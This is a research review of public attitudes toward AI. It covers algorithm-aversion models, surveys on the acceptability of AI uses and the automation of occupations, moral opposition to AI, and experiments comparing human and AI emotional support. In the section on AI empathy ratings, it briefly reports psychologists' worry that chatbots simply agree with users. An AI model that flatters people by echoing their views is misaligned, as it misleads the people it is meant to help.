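The left side is the quality the judge expects, which combines the evidence with the judge's prior belief about how able humans or algorithms are. The better the evidence, the less the prior belief counts. The term on the right, *c*, is the judge's dislike of work from that source, which evidence of quality doesn't reduce. Good information should therefore remove aversion that comes from low expectations but not aversion that comes from dislike. This is close to the distinction between performance-based and principle-based objections.

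Antoniou then told participants that either human economists or AI chatbots had written five answers to economic questions, and asked them to judge whether the answers were correct. Participants did not favour the answers attributed to humans, whether the questions were objective or subjective. The result weakens the claim that people are averse to algorithms in general. But few people want to reserve answering economic questions for humans, so the experiment had little chance of detecting an aversion that applies only to AI therapists or judges.

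### Five moral qualities

The explanations so far mostly treat refusal as a judgement about what AI can do. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, treat it as a moral judgement and try to predict it from a few qualities people see in each use of AI. They surveyed 589 Americans, a sample representative by sex, age and political affiliation.

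The study covered 100 items. The 50 personal ones ranged from ordering groceries to having a romantic relationship with a robot, and the 50 organisational ones from office work to criminal sentencing. Twenty of the 100 items concerned how people treat AI, such as thanking it or lying to it, rather than what they hand over to it. The researchers tested twelve candidate qualities in a pilot survey of 120 people and kept the five that predicted best: whether the use is risky, benefits someone, is dishonest, is unnatural, or reduces accountability.

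Each participant saw twelve items from one half of the list. They first reported their experience with each item, then ticked whichever of the five qualities applied and rated how acceptable it was from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). For every item, the researchers calculated the average rating and the share of people who had ticked each quality.

The researchers used these shares to predict each item's average acceptability, with a formula fitted to the other 99 items. The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variation in the averages, compared with 69.6% when the formula used only risk and benefit. Judgements of dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability therefore improved the predictions considerably.

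For the 40 organisational uses, the formula is:

acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risk + 1.05 × benefit − 2.27 × dishonesty − 2.62 × unnaturalness − 0.99 × reduced accountability

Each quality is a share between 0 and 1. If everyone ticked "unnatural" instead of nobody, for instance, the predicted rating would fall by 2.62 points. The lowest-rated item of all was allowing an AI to make decisions about launching nuclear bombs:

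| Quality | Share who ticked it | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.94 | −1.54 |
| Benefit | 0.08 | +0.08 |
| Dishonesty | 0.38 | −0.86 |
| Unnaturalness | 0.62 | −1.62 |
| Reduced accountability | 0.64 | −0.63 |

These effects lower the rating from 5.92 to 1.34, compared with an observed average of 1.31. Unnaturalness lowers the rating slightly more than risk does, although far more people ticked risk.

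This close match is weaker evidence for the formula than it looks, because the nuclear question was one of the 40 uses from which the researchers estimated it. The formula fits some of the other uses less well. For using AI to decide who is eligible for government benefits, it gives 4.06, just on the acceptable side of the neutral point of 4, but participants' average was 3.59. For replacing a worker because an AI does the job more efficiently, it gives 4.05, but the average was 3.68. The five qualities don't directly include losing a job or income, which may be why people judged both uses more harshly than the formula predicts.

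A separate formula for personal uses gives much more weight to benefit (2.72) and almost none to reduced accountability (−0.11). It may help explain why participants found relying on AI for spiritual guidance less acceptable (3.03) than relying on it for emotional support in a personal crisis (4.25). Many people called both unnatural (73% for spiritual guidance and 58% for emotional support), and slightly fewer thought spiritual guidance risky than emotional support. But 62% saw a benefit in emotional support and only 27% saw one in spiritual guidance, a gap that accounts for about three quarters of the difference between the two predicted ratings. Spiritual guidance from AI may seem unacceptable largely because most people see no benefit in it.

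The 91.4% applies to average ratings. Individual ratings vary far more, and differences between the items accounted for 36.7% of that variation. The rest reflects differences between people and chance. The formula can therefore predict how the American public will rank a new use of AI much better than it can predict what one person will think of it.

Eriksson and colleagues also found that people with more experience of AI were more accepting of it, with a modest correlation of 0.22. For particular uses, the typical correlation was 0.34 for personal uses and 0.21 for organisational ones, which people may have encountered without choosing to. People with experience of a use saw more benefit in it and less risk, dishonesty and unnaturalness, and these perceptions accounted for about 44% of the link between experience and acceptance. Across items, more familiar uses also tended to be more accepted,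 with correlations of about 0.7. The survey took place only once, so it can't show whether experience made people more accepting or whether accepting people were readier to try AI.

### Reasons or rationalisations?

The formula assumes that people notice the qualities of a use of AI and then judge it. They may instead decide that something is wrong first, then tick whatever boxes express their disapproval. In the moralization studies by Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, many opponents were insensitive to consequences, which also suggests that stated reasons don't always support the judgment.

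Some participants in Eriksson and colleagues' study presumably ticked "dishonest" to mean "bad", and "unnatural" would serve that purpose even better. Of the participants, 38% called it dishonest to let an AI decide on nuclear launches, although the description mentions no deception. Only 3% called it dishonest to let AI manage electricity and water systems. If the share for nuclear weapons had also been 3%, the formula would have predicted a rating of 2.14 instead of 1.34.

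To test whether people cite these qualities only as excuses, the researchers compared people who found a use acceptable with people who found it unacceptable. If so, the two groups should not agree about which uses have the qualities. They agreed fairly well about risk (a correlation of 0.69) and reduced accountability (0.66), and somewhat less about dishonesty (0.59) and unnaturalness (0.55). They hardly agreed about benefit (0.20), the strongest predictor for personal uses. Benefit is therefore the quality most open to rationalisation, and the explanation of spiritual guidance above depends on it.

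In their strictest check, the researchers took an equally weighted average of the two groups' perceptions of each item, so that a use would not score badly just because more of its raters disapproved of it. The five qualities then predicted 46.6% of the variation in acceptability, about half the original figure.

The qualities' true influence probably lies between the two figures. The 91.4% is too high if raters' verdicts influenced which qualities they ticked, as seems to have happened. The 46.6% may be too low, because each item had only about 70 raters, and very few of them can have found the nuclear item acceptable. An average based on so few people is unreliable, so it predicts poorly.

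Neither figure shows that the qualities cause the verdicts, because the researchers did not change people's perceptions and test whether acceptance changed too. Castelo and colleagues ran that kind of test by describing the same stock forecast as objective or subjective, and reliance on the algorithm changed. But their experiments concerned how effective an algorithm seemed, and perceptions of dishonesty or unnaturalness may be harder to change.

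### What each explanation predicts if AI improves

Suppose an AI matchmaker had a far better record than any human one. On Castelo and colleagues' account, that might not persuade people unless they also believed that data can measure compatibility or that the AI understands feelings. According to the capability-personalization framework, people would still refuse unless they felt the matchmaker treated them as individuals. Lubars and Tan's results suggest that acceptance would rise as people came to trust the AI's ability and its concern for their interests, though someone who enjoys looking for a partner might keep doing it anyway.

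Eriksson and colleagues' formula gives the most optimistic forecast. Their participants rated the acceptability of relying exclusively on AI to find and select a partner at 2.65. If everybody saw a benefit in it, nobody saw any risk, and the other three qualities stayed the same, the formula would give about 5.3, well on the acceptable side.

For nuclear weapons the same calculation gives only 3.85, just below neutral. Here the formula and the capability-personalization framework disagree. Nobody needs a missile launch tailored to them, so the framework implies that people would prefer an AI once it seemed more capable than a general. On the moral account, even a safe and useful system would remain unacceptable because it would still seem dishonest, unnatural and unaccountable. Bigman and Gray's idea that people don't want machines to make moral decisions because machines lack minds would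 also predict a lasting refusal.

These calculations apply the formula beyond what the survey can support, because the survey compares different uses of AI at one moment, and opinion about a single use may not change in the same way over time. A successful AI matchmaker might also come to seem less unnatural, which would raise its rating further. A perfect record would matter only if people believed it, and Castelo and colleagues' work gives some reason to doubt that they would when the task involves love.

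## Does the refusal fade when AI does the job better?

In Friis and Riley's survey, Americans said they would accept AI in most occupations once it did the work better than people, but would still refuse it in about one in eight. The survey asked people directly about a better AI instead of inferring their answer from how they rate AI's uses today. Other researchers have found that opposition also depends heavily on the person answering, whatever the task, which makes the survey's results harder to interpret.

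### Better and cheaper than people

For a working paper published in October 2025, Friis and Riley surveyed 2,357 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, ethnicity and politics. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, participants rated a sample of the 940 occupations twice, first for AI as it was at the time and then for an imagined AI that outperformed people at lower cost. The paper's abstract, which Market Designer reproduces, gives a total of 23,570 ratings, which works out to ten occupations per participant and about 25 participants per occupation.

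The public supported automating 30% of occupations with current AI and 58% with the better AI. Support for using AI to assist workers was far wider and barely changed. About 94% of respondents favoured it with current AI and nearly 96% with the better version, according to SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a Harvard Business School article reposted by the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics. The two pairs of figures are not strictly comparable, because the automation figures are shares of occupations and the others are shares of people.

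Friis and Riley developed a repugnance scale from 1 to 7 to identify moral objections. It measures how strongly people believe that using AI in a job is wrong whatever the benefits, and it draws on ideas of human dignity, betrayal and absolute prohibition. The table shows occupations from the top and bottom of the ranking.

| Most repugnant to automate | Score (1–7) | Least repugnant to automate | Score (1–7) |
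|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

About 12% of occupations, including funeral directors and artists, were off limits because people found automating them repugnant. These jobs typically involve caregiving, emotional labour, public speaking or spiritual leadership.

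Athletes seem out of place among the jobs people refuse to hand over to AI, since a robot sprinter would hardly harm anyone. People probably object because they watch a race to see what a human body can do, so a faster machine would not be doing the athlete's job better. Some people may feel the same about priests. If so, they cannot imagine "an AI that outperforms humans" in these jobs, and their refusal is weak evidence of how they would react to real progress.

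Assuming that the 58% and the 12% don't overlap, people neither support automating the remaining 30% or so of occupations nor find the idea strongly repugnant. SUFE's examples of jobs that people hesitate to automate even with better AI include nuclear reactor operators, sports medicine physicians and bakers. Respondents may not have believed that an AI could run a reactor more safely than people, or they may have thought of the bakers who would lose their jobs. The Berkman Klein Center's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a short notice from a Harvard research centre, attributes resistance to doubts about feasibility rather than ethical objections. That explanation fits the jobs that moved from refusal to support but not the 12%, and it may not fit this middle group.

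Friis and Riley also compared how capable AI is with how acceptable people find it. In "moral friction" zones, such as the work of school psychologists and fraud examiners, AI is capable but people reject it. In "latent" zones, such as the work of cashiers and conveyor operators, people would accept AI, but it can't do the job yet. Better technology would make AI usable in the latent zones, but in the friction zones it would only increase what people give up by refusing it.

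Fraud examiners are a surprising example, because 70% of Americans in Kennedy and colleagues' national survey accepted at least a small role for AI in searching for financial crimes. The two results are compatible if people want AI to help examiners but not replace them.

The occupations where the public resists AI tend to pay more than others and employ a disproportionate share of White and female workers. Friis and Riley therefore warn that resistance could reinforce economic and racial inequality, even as it partly reduces inequality between men and women. Childcare is an exception on wages because it pays poorly. The warning also depends on public opinion affecting which jobs employers automate. A hospital might keep its therapists because patients insist on them, but few of an insurer's customers will know whether a person or a machine files its records.

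### The limits of an imagined AI

The participants had to imagine the better AI, and some probably did so more vividly than others. Someone who can't picture a machine comforting a child may go on rating the machine they know, so their doubt about its performance looks like an objection on principle. Others may accept automation more readily in a survey than they would in practice, because agreeing to a hypothetical change has no consequences. Riley says in SUFE's article that "maybe people won't be as comfortable when it actually starts happening". The survey did not ask participants about automating their own occupations, where they would have had most to lose.

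The better AI was also cheaper, so the survey can't separate the effect of quality from that of price. Participants also rated each occupation twice, so they could see what had changed between the questions, which may have encouraged some to change their answers.

The 30% and 58% are shares of occupations, so the rise doesn't mean that 28% of people changed their minds. If most occupations were already near the dividing line, a modest change in opinion could have moved many of them across it. With 25 raters per occupation, chance can also put a borderline job on either side. If exactly half of the public supported automating a job, samples of 25 would typically show support between 30% and 70%. These errors largely cancel out in the total for 940 occupations, but they make the result for any single job uncertain.

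Even when most people support automating an occupation, a large minority may oppose it. If 60% of people would accept an AI pharmacist, the 40% who would not still need medicines.

*When it really matters* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants could recognise that an algorithm was better than a human expert. They were less willing to use the algorithm for more important decisions, where relying on the weaker expert does the most harm. Knowing that an algorithm performs better is therefore not always enough to make people use it.

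Signs of improvement may help more. *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI* (Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 905 participants in which the preference for humans over AI shrank when both had improved over time. This included tattoo design, a creative task where one might expect a firm preference for humans. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five studies with 1,167 participants, who had financial incentives and used algorithms more in financial and healthcare tasks when a label described the algorithms as learning. Perhaps people forgive the mistakes of a system that is getting better, as they would those of a trainee. These experiments concern objections to performance, though, and did not test whether people would accept an AI in a role such as priest.

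### Expectations, dislike and refusal at any price

Antoniou's model helps to show what better performance can and can't change. In the model, aversion to algorithms is the gap between how people evaluate human work and how they evaluate an algorithm's work when the evidence of quality is the same:

aversion = [*τ*<sub>*q*</sub> ÷ (*τ*<sub>*q*</sub> + *τ*<sub>*η*</sub>)] × (*μ*<sub>*H*</sub> − *μ*<sub>*A*</sub>) + (*c*<sub>*A*</sub> − *c*<sub>*H*</sub>)

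Here *μ*<sub>*H*</sub> and *μ*<sub>*A*</sub> are the abilities people expect of humans and algorithms, and *c*<sub>*H*</sub> and *c*<sub>*A*</sub> are how much they dislike work from each source. The fraction is the weight people give to their expectations. It depends on how firm those expectations are (*τ*<sub>*q*</sub>) and how precise the evidence is (*τ*<sub>*η*</sub>).

Suppose people expect human work to be 2 points better than an algorithm's, and their dislike of the algorithm's work adds another half point to their aversion, whatever its quality. If they then see evidence that the two are equally good, their aversion stays close to 2.5 points when that evidence is very weak. It falls to 1.5 when the evidence is as precise as their expectations, and to the half point of dislike when the evidence is perfect.

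Friis and Riley's second question in effect described AI as more able. In Antoniou's model, people would then refuse only if their dislike of AI outweighed its advantage. A large enough improvement in AI would overcome any such dislike, but not moral repugnance as Friis and Riley define it. Their survey described only one better AI, so only people's stated reasons can distinguish a strong dislike from a refusal that no improvement would change.

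*Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (Chan and Kurtis, 2026) describes an experiment, registered in May 2026, that could separate people whose refusal fades as AI improves from people whose refusal doesn't. Chan and Kurtis planned to ask about 1,500 American adults to choose between human decisions and decisions made by either autonomous weapons or AI judges. The AI option is first presented as a 1% improvement, then 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and people who still refuse see offers of up to 100%. Separate questions cover performance, equal treatment and cost, and anyone who turns down every offer counts as a "never-switcher".

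The researchers also set aside $100 for an organisation that campaigns against AI in the relevant field, and let participants change the amount. Participants earn the largest bonus, 75 cents, if they leave the donation alone, and nothing if they cancel or double it. Giving up money to change the donation is therefore some evidence of conviction, but the researchers carry out only one randomly selected participant's decision, so the expected cost to each person is tiny.

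In Antoniou's own experiment, people judged answers attributed to economists or chatbots and did not have to imagine anything. The 349 participants, all in the UK, earned 50 pence for each correct judgement. A control group was not told the source, and all three groups saw the same answers, three correct and two wrong. Half of the participants had questions with clear mathematical answers, and the rest had questions that called for more judgement, such as whether a rent freeze would ease a housing crisis.

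Antoniou scored the answers by subtracting the number each person judged incorrect from the number they judged correct. On the questions of judgement, answers attributed to economists scored 0.26 points higher than those attributed to chatbots. On the mathematical questions, answers attributed to chatbots scored 0.12 points higher. Neither gap was reliably different from zero.

The result doesn't rule out a weak dislike of AI. Antoniou calculates that the study had only about a 52% chance of detecting a small to moderate effect. On the questions of judgement, the results are compatible with an advantage for humans of up to about 0.9 points, or nearly one changed verdict for every two participants. Participants were also paid for accuracy, which gave them a reason to set any dislike aside. Antoniou adds that aversion may matter more when people delegate a decision to an algorithm and may regret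 the outcome.

### Opposition that ignores results

In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues surveyed representative samples of Americans to find people whose opposition to AI does not depend on what it achieves. Between 6% and 44% opposed AI outright, depending on the use.

Besides consequence insensitivity, most opponents showed two other signs of moral conviction. One is quantity insensitivity, the view that a little of something is as wrong as a lot. The other is universalism, the view that it is wrong for everyone, whatever the local custom. Someone who held both views would object to one AI-generated painting as firmly as to a thousand, even in a country where people accepted them.

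If most opponents of each use disregarded its risks and benefits, these committed opponents made up more than 3% of Americans for the least opposed use and more than 22% for the most opposed. Their share of all opponents also varied. In an early version of the paper, they were the majority for three of four uses (art, companionship and legal work), which implies that they were not for the fourth.

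People who opposed AI on moral grounds usually gave practical reasons, so their moral convictions were not always easy to recognise. A company might respond to a complaint about accuracy by making its product more accurate and find that the critic still objects. But practical reasons can also be sincere. Someone who doubts that any company would ever deliver a harmless AI may answer "my view would not change" because the question seems unrealistic, and the survey would record this distrust as a moral conviction.

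The researchers then tested whether people hold a separate moral view about each use or one view about AI in general. They used structural equation modelling, a statistical method for inferring hidden attitudes from patterns in people's answers. A single hidden factor explained the answers best. People who condemned one use of AI tended to condemn the others too, including making art and doing legal work. The researchers interpret this factor as a general moral sentiment that comes before the reasons people give. The model doesn't show which came first, and a shared distrust of technology companies or a habit of giving strong answers could produce the same pattern.

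Moralization scores also predicted behaviour, which is harder to explain as a habit of answering surveys. The researchers invited participants back 75 and 573 days after the original surveys for a task in which using AI would benefit them (another version of the paper calls it a grading task). People whose earlier moralization score was one standard deviation higher used AI 42% less, so they were reluctant to use it but did not refuse entirely.

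People's earlier moral views about AI predicted who would use it for grading, even though grading has little in common with art or companionship. This suggests that the views were about AI in general. They still predicted behaviour after 573 days, during which AI improved a great deal. The result doesn't prove that moral views caused the reluctance, because people who disapprove of AI may also have less practice with it or expect less of it.

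### A fixed core or a general attitude?

Friis and Riley describe a public that accepts AI in most jobs and protects a small core of them. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues describe a minority with moral objections to AI in general, which they express through whichever use they happen to be asked about. Both can be right, because one study compares jobs and the other compares people. A simple formula can combine them:

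a person's opposition to AI in a task = average opposition to AI in that task + that person's general attitude to AI + everything else

Here a positive attitude score means more hostility to AI than average. The average repugnance score is 5.91 for clergy and 2.17 for file clerks. In an invented example, someone two points less hostile to AI than average would score about 3.9 for clergy, just below the midpoint of 4. Someone two points more hostile than average would score about 4.2 for file clerks, just above it. The average can therefore place clergy firmly in the core even if some people would accept an AI priest and others would object to an AI file clerk.

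The task clearly matters. Repugnance varies widely between occupations, and outright opposition ranged from 6% to 44% in Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues' samples. In a survey of 20 countries, Dong and colleagues found that a person's fear of AI in an occupation was linked to a mismatch between the psychological traits they thought the job needed and those they thought AI could have. A general attitude toward AI would not produce this link on its own. Eriksson and colleagues' five qualities, such as risk and unnaturalness, predicted which uses Americans found acceptable on average.

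But the wide spread of individual ratings in Eriksson and colleagues' survey suggests that the person matters too. Antoniou's results give weaker evidence of this. Participants who expressed more trust in algorithms in general rated the chatbots' answers more favourably, but their average trust in algorithms for six particular tasks was not reliably linked to their ratings. Antoniou found no aversion on average, but that isn't evidence against a minority with strong convictions, because a few dozen such people could have too little effect on the average to be noticed.

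The fixed core better explains which jobs the public protects, and the general attitude helps explain who keeps objecting to AI in the others. The weakest part of the first account is the claim that the core is fixed. Friis and Riley asked people in a single survey how they would react to an AI they had never seen, and moral objections to other practices, such as lending at interest, have faded over time.

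The two accounts also lead to different expectations as AI improves. If the core of the refusal comes from the tasks themselves, better AI in accounting should not make people more willing to accept AI in the pulpit. If a general attitude toward AI matters as much, people who come to like AI at work may start to mind it less in church, while a scandal over one product could harden opinion against all of them. A general attitude also implies that some people will keep objecting to AI even in jobs that most people are happy to hand over. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) accepts that an absolute moral objection to AI could be reasonable and asks whether it is, given what researchers know about AI and about how people come to moralize things. That is a separate question from whether the objection will last, and better AI may not settle either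 one.

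## Do people refuse emotional support from AI?

Friis and Riley's respondents considered marriage and family therapists among the workers it would be most repugnant to replace with AI. Yet nearly a third of adults who use generative AI turn to it for emotional support or other help with their mental health, according to Gawel's *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (2026). In experiments, people rate AI's words of comfort highly but rate them lower once they learn that an AI wrote them, and they often still choose a human. These results are consistent if people care about both how good a message is and whether a person meant it.

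### Why AI's words score well

Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, asked 556 people to rate the compassion in replies meant for someone else. Participants read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply from a person and one from the AI model GPT-4, and rated each reply from 1 to 5.

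In two experiments, the researchers compared GPT-4 with the best five of ten people who had written replies online. In the other two, they compared it with volunteers from crisis hotlines in Toronto. When participants did not know who had written each reply, GPT-4 scored 0.65 points higher than the online writers in one experiment and 0.83 points higher than the hotline volunteers in another. Its lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones.

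The hotline volunteers were at a disadvantage, however. They train to comfort callers by telephone, where they can ask questions and hear a voice, but here they had to write a single reply to a stranger's paragraph. Language models are especially good at this kind of writing. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Mark Thornton compares their replies to the average of a crowd's guesses, which is usually better than most of the individual guesses. A model blends the ways that countless people have comforted one another, without the awkwardness of any single attempt. On this account, AI's comfort comes from humans, like the words on Radu's printed sympathy card.

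A high rating also doesn't show that a reply helped anyone. Thornton and the psychologist Desmond Ong both worry that chatbots reinforce whatever the user already thinks. A friend who says "I think you're being unfair to your sister" may be more useful than a chatbot that agrees, but would probably be rated less compassionate.

### What the AI label changes

To measure the label effect in emotional support, researchers have to keep the words the same and change only who people believe wrote them. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, which covers nine studies with 6,282 participants. In one, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds, believing that either an AI or another participant was writing to them. An AI wrote every reply, responding to each participant's own story.

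Participants who believed a person had written the reply found it more empathic than those who believed an AI had. The gap in this study was modest (*d* = 0.34). If we picked one participant at random from each group, the one who believed a person wrote the reply would rate it higher about 60% of the time. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study with 272 people and a newer AI model and found a somewhat larger gap (*d* = 0.47), though both groups still rated the replies above 8 out of 10 on average.

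Rubin and colleagues had the AI write replies that each emphasised understanding, sharing the person's feelings or care. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that replies emphasising understanding seemed almost equally empathic whether they were labelled as human or AI. Replies emphasising shared feelings or care seemed more empathic when participants thought they came from a human.

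This pattern makes sense if people consider who wrote a message when judging what its words can't prove. A woman who has quarrelled with her sister can check whether a reply correctly describes why she is hurt, but not whether the writer is sorry for her. She has to judge that from what she knows about the writer, and most people assume that a chatbot feels nothing.

In Rubin and colleagues' studies, participants who were told that a human had replied but suspected that AI had helped rated the reply as less empathic and less supportive. Zhao's smaller sample showed a similar difference, but not a reliable one. If the suspicion itself lowered the ratings, the spread of AI writing could also devalue sincere messages that people write themselves.

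Other experiments have found smaller or larger effects from labelling text as AI-written. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, showed people advice for a friend facing a possible break-up. In their first experiment, with 641 participants, the label had no reliable effect, and GPT-4's advice scored higher than human advice on overall quality whatever the label. They present this as a challenge to earlier findings, but average ratings for all four qualities they measured were lower under the AI label, whether a person or GPT-4 had written the text. The researchers also excluded almost a third of the original participants, who couldn't remember what they had been told about the author.

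Festor and colleagues then repeated the label on every page, with a picture of a robot or a person beside it. This time the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60 out of 5, and of shared feeling from 3.41 to 3.08. The label seems to lower ratings only when people notice it, and people who open a chatbot usually know they are talking to an AI.

Knowing which replies came from AI can shrink, erase or reverse its lead, depending on the setting. Among onlookers in Ovsyannikova and colleagues' study, knowing the source cut AI's lead over hotline volunteers from 0.83 points to 0.38. In an earlier experiment they describe, people who received replies about their own problems felt equally heard by AI and by humans when the replies were accurately labeled. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* reports that human therapy transcripts scored much higher than AI ones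 once readers knew the true sources, even for factual correctness. Readers may hold AI to a stricter standard where they expect a trained professional.

### Choosing between a human and an AI

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided what each participant would receive. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose between human and AI empathy and told them truthfully which was which.

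In one trial, the participant reads a story in which they visit their father to finally tell him how much they care about him, but find an ambulance outside the house because he has died in his sleep. They imagine the scene and type three words for how they feel. They then pick one of two decks of cards on the screen, marked "HUMAN" and "AI", and see a reply to the story. One of five student research assistants wrote each reply in the "HUMAN" deck, and ChatGPT wrote those in the "AI" deck. The participant rates the reply, for example on whether it makes them feel comforted, and goes on to another story.

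Participants therefore choose a source before reading the message, and never see what the other deck would have offered. Their choice shows whom they want to hear from, separately from how they rate the message they got. Preferring a clumsy note from a person to an eloquent one from a machine is not contradictory, though Wenger and colleagues call the result a paradox.

The table gives the results of the four experiments. The last column shows how much higher participants rated AI's replies on a seven-point scale, for overall quality in the first experiment and for empathy in the others.

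| Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Human chosen | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 people online | student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 196 students | student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 195 students | selected online writers and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 148 people online | other people online | 58.4% | 0.26 |

With better human writers, the gap in ratings nearly disappeared, and participants in that experiment also chose humans most often. In the last and most realistic experiment, participants described six situations from their own lives and chose a source for each, knowing they would later receive real replies to two of them. The share choosing humans was almost the same as in the experiments with imagined stories.

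These figures show a preference for humans, but hardly a refusal of AI, which participants chose about four times in ten. All 196 students in the second experiment picked the AI deck at least once, as did 147 of the 152 participants in the first. The students' choices look as if they all had the same mild preference for humans. If each student had a 57.8% chance of choosing the human on every trial, about 69% would have picked humans in most of their 20 trials, and 69% did. If a sizeable group had firmly refused AI, the number of human choices would have varied more from student to student.

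Choices varied more from person to person when participants used their own experiences, so some people may have settled preferences that don't show up when the misfortunes are imaginary. Over twenty trials of sad stories, people can also try the AI deck out of curiosity and lose nothing, but a man whose father has really died may want to hear from only one kind of source.

Participants rated AI only in the trials where they had asked for it, and they may have asked when they expected it to do well. AI's lead in the ratings therefore shows that people who choose its comfort tend to like it, but not that everyone would.

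In these experiments, the human alternative to AI was always a stranger, usually one who was writing as a task. Wenger and colleagues acknowledge that a reply from someone the participant knows might compare differently with AI. People in mourning rarely have to choose between a chatbot and an unknown research assistant, and they may have a brother to call, or no one. The experiments therefore probably understate how strongly people would prefer a human they are close to. They also don't show that people generally prefer a stranger to AI, since most participants in a 2026 study by Shi and colleagues chose the AI.

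### What people want from a human

Some people will wait a long time for a human to read their story, even if that person won't reply. In an earlier version of Rubin and colleagues' paper, *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, participants could get an immediate AI reply or wait for a person, and some were willing to wait up to two years. Those whose story a human would only read were willing to wait as long as those who would get a human reply, so the hope of a better-written reply can't explain why the first group would wait.

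Nautilus reports that 40% of participants would wait two years for a letter from a person, while 60% preferred an immediate reply from a chatbot. Those who chose the chatbot mainly wanted speed or were curious, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. The choice to wait may reflect a belief about who should hear about emotional matters more than a plan, since a letter in two years does little for someone who wants comfort now, and participants presumably did not expect to be held to their answer.

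Those who waited said they wanted someone who could understand them, share their feelings and care about them. This is a wish for authenticity, meaning that the feeling a message expresses is real. A related experiment, *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), had people judge apologies and accusations with and without an AI label. It found that labelled messages are, in the words of its subtitle, "less diagnostic of the sender's moral character", so readers learn less about the sender from them. Readers can normally infer from a kind message that somebody is kind and has them in mind, but they can't if an AI wrote it.

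Effort is a less convincing explanation. The Association for Psychological Science describes the view that people value empathy because giving it takes effort, such as time and attention. Wenger and colleagues' participants preferred replies that seemed to have taken effort, and effort mattered more for human replies than for AI ones. But they thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans. Some may have answered as if the AI were a person, or judged effort by the length and polish of the text. Either way, they can't have chosen humans because they believed AI made no effort.

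People may confide in a chatbot because it won't think less of them, or hold back because the company behind it may keep a record. In the Pew Research Center survey of June 2026, 34% of Americans used chatbots for health reasons, and about half of them (18% of Americans) did so partly to get information they were uncomfortable talking about. Among all these health users, 29% were very comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot and 26% were uncomfortable. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, however, privacy worries did not predict how much people would hand over.

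The wish for a relationship is the hardest motive to test. Ong points out that someone who comforts a friend today becomes a person that friend can turn to next year. Neither ChatGPT nor an unknown research assistant can offer that. Since participants still leaned towards the human, authenticity probably accounts for much of the preference in these experiments. In ordinary life, a relationship would strengthen that preference.

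The objection to emotional support from AI is principle-based, since people still lean towards humans even though AI's writing already scores higher. But the objection depends on a belief that chatbots don't care about anyone, and it might weaken if that belief changed.

### The same comfort in different settings

If authenticity matters, people may still demand it only in some settings. *Constructing Replaceability* (2026), a paper in the sociology journal *Work and Occupations*, examines why the same AI technology replaces identical emotional labour in one setting but not another. Emotional labour is managing feelings as part of a job, such as staying warm with an angry customer. The paper rejects the two usual explanations, the nature of the task and the capability of the technology. Its subtitle points instead to "authenticity regimes".

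Each setting may have its own rules about whose feelings have to be real. A passenger whose suitcase is lost may accept "we're so sorry" from an airline's chatbot, because hardly anyone expects a call centre worker to feel sad about a lost suitcase. The same words from a hospice's chatbot would offend many families. Laboratory experiments show everyone the same deck of cards whatever the setting, so they can't be used to predict where organisations will use AI to comfort people. Friis and Riley's survey has a similar limit, because its single score for therapists covers both work on a crisis ward and a course on sleeping better.

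If people refuse emotional support from AI because of the rules of a particular setting, their refusal may be less permanent than it sounds, even if they state it as a principle, since those rules can change. But an organisation that stops providing human comfort has not shown that the people it serves no longer want it.

### Worries about other people

People who accept a chatbot's comfort for themselves may still think it bad for others. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, report what adults in Pew's June survey thought chatbots do to people who use them for support:

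| Support with | Help more | Hurt more | Not sure | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 22% | 29% | 31% | 18% |
| Depression | 17% | 36% | 33% | 14% |
| Loneliness | 19% | 39% | 27% | 14% |

Opinion is negative but far from settled, since about three in ten people had no view on each question. The two sides are closer when the problem sounds milder, which suggests that many people are weighing risks rather than objecting to AI comfort itself. Someone who thought AI comfort was wrong regardless of its effects could still answer that it helps.

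Adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support more than older people do, and they are more likely to have an opinion about it. Only 15% were not sure whether chatbots help or hurt lonely people, compared with 40% of those aged 65 and over. This is why more of the under-30s thought that chatbots hurt lonely people (49%, compared with 32%). Among people who took a side, the under-30s were slightly less negative, with 68% thinking that chatbots do more harm than good, compared with 74% of the older group. For depression, the figures were 64% and 80%.

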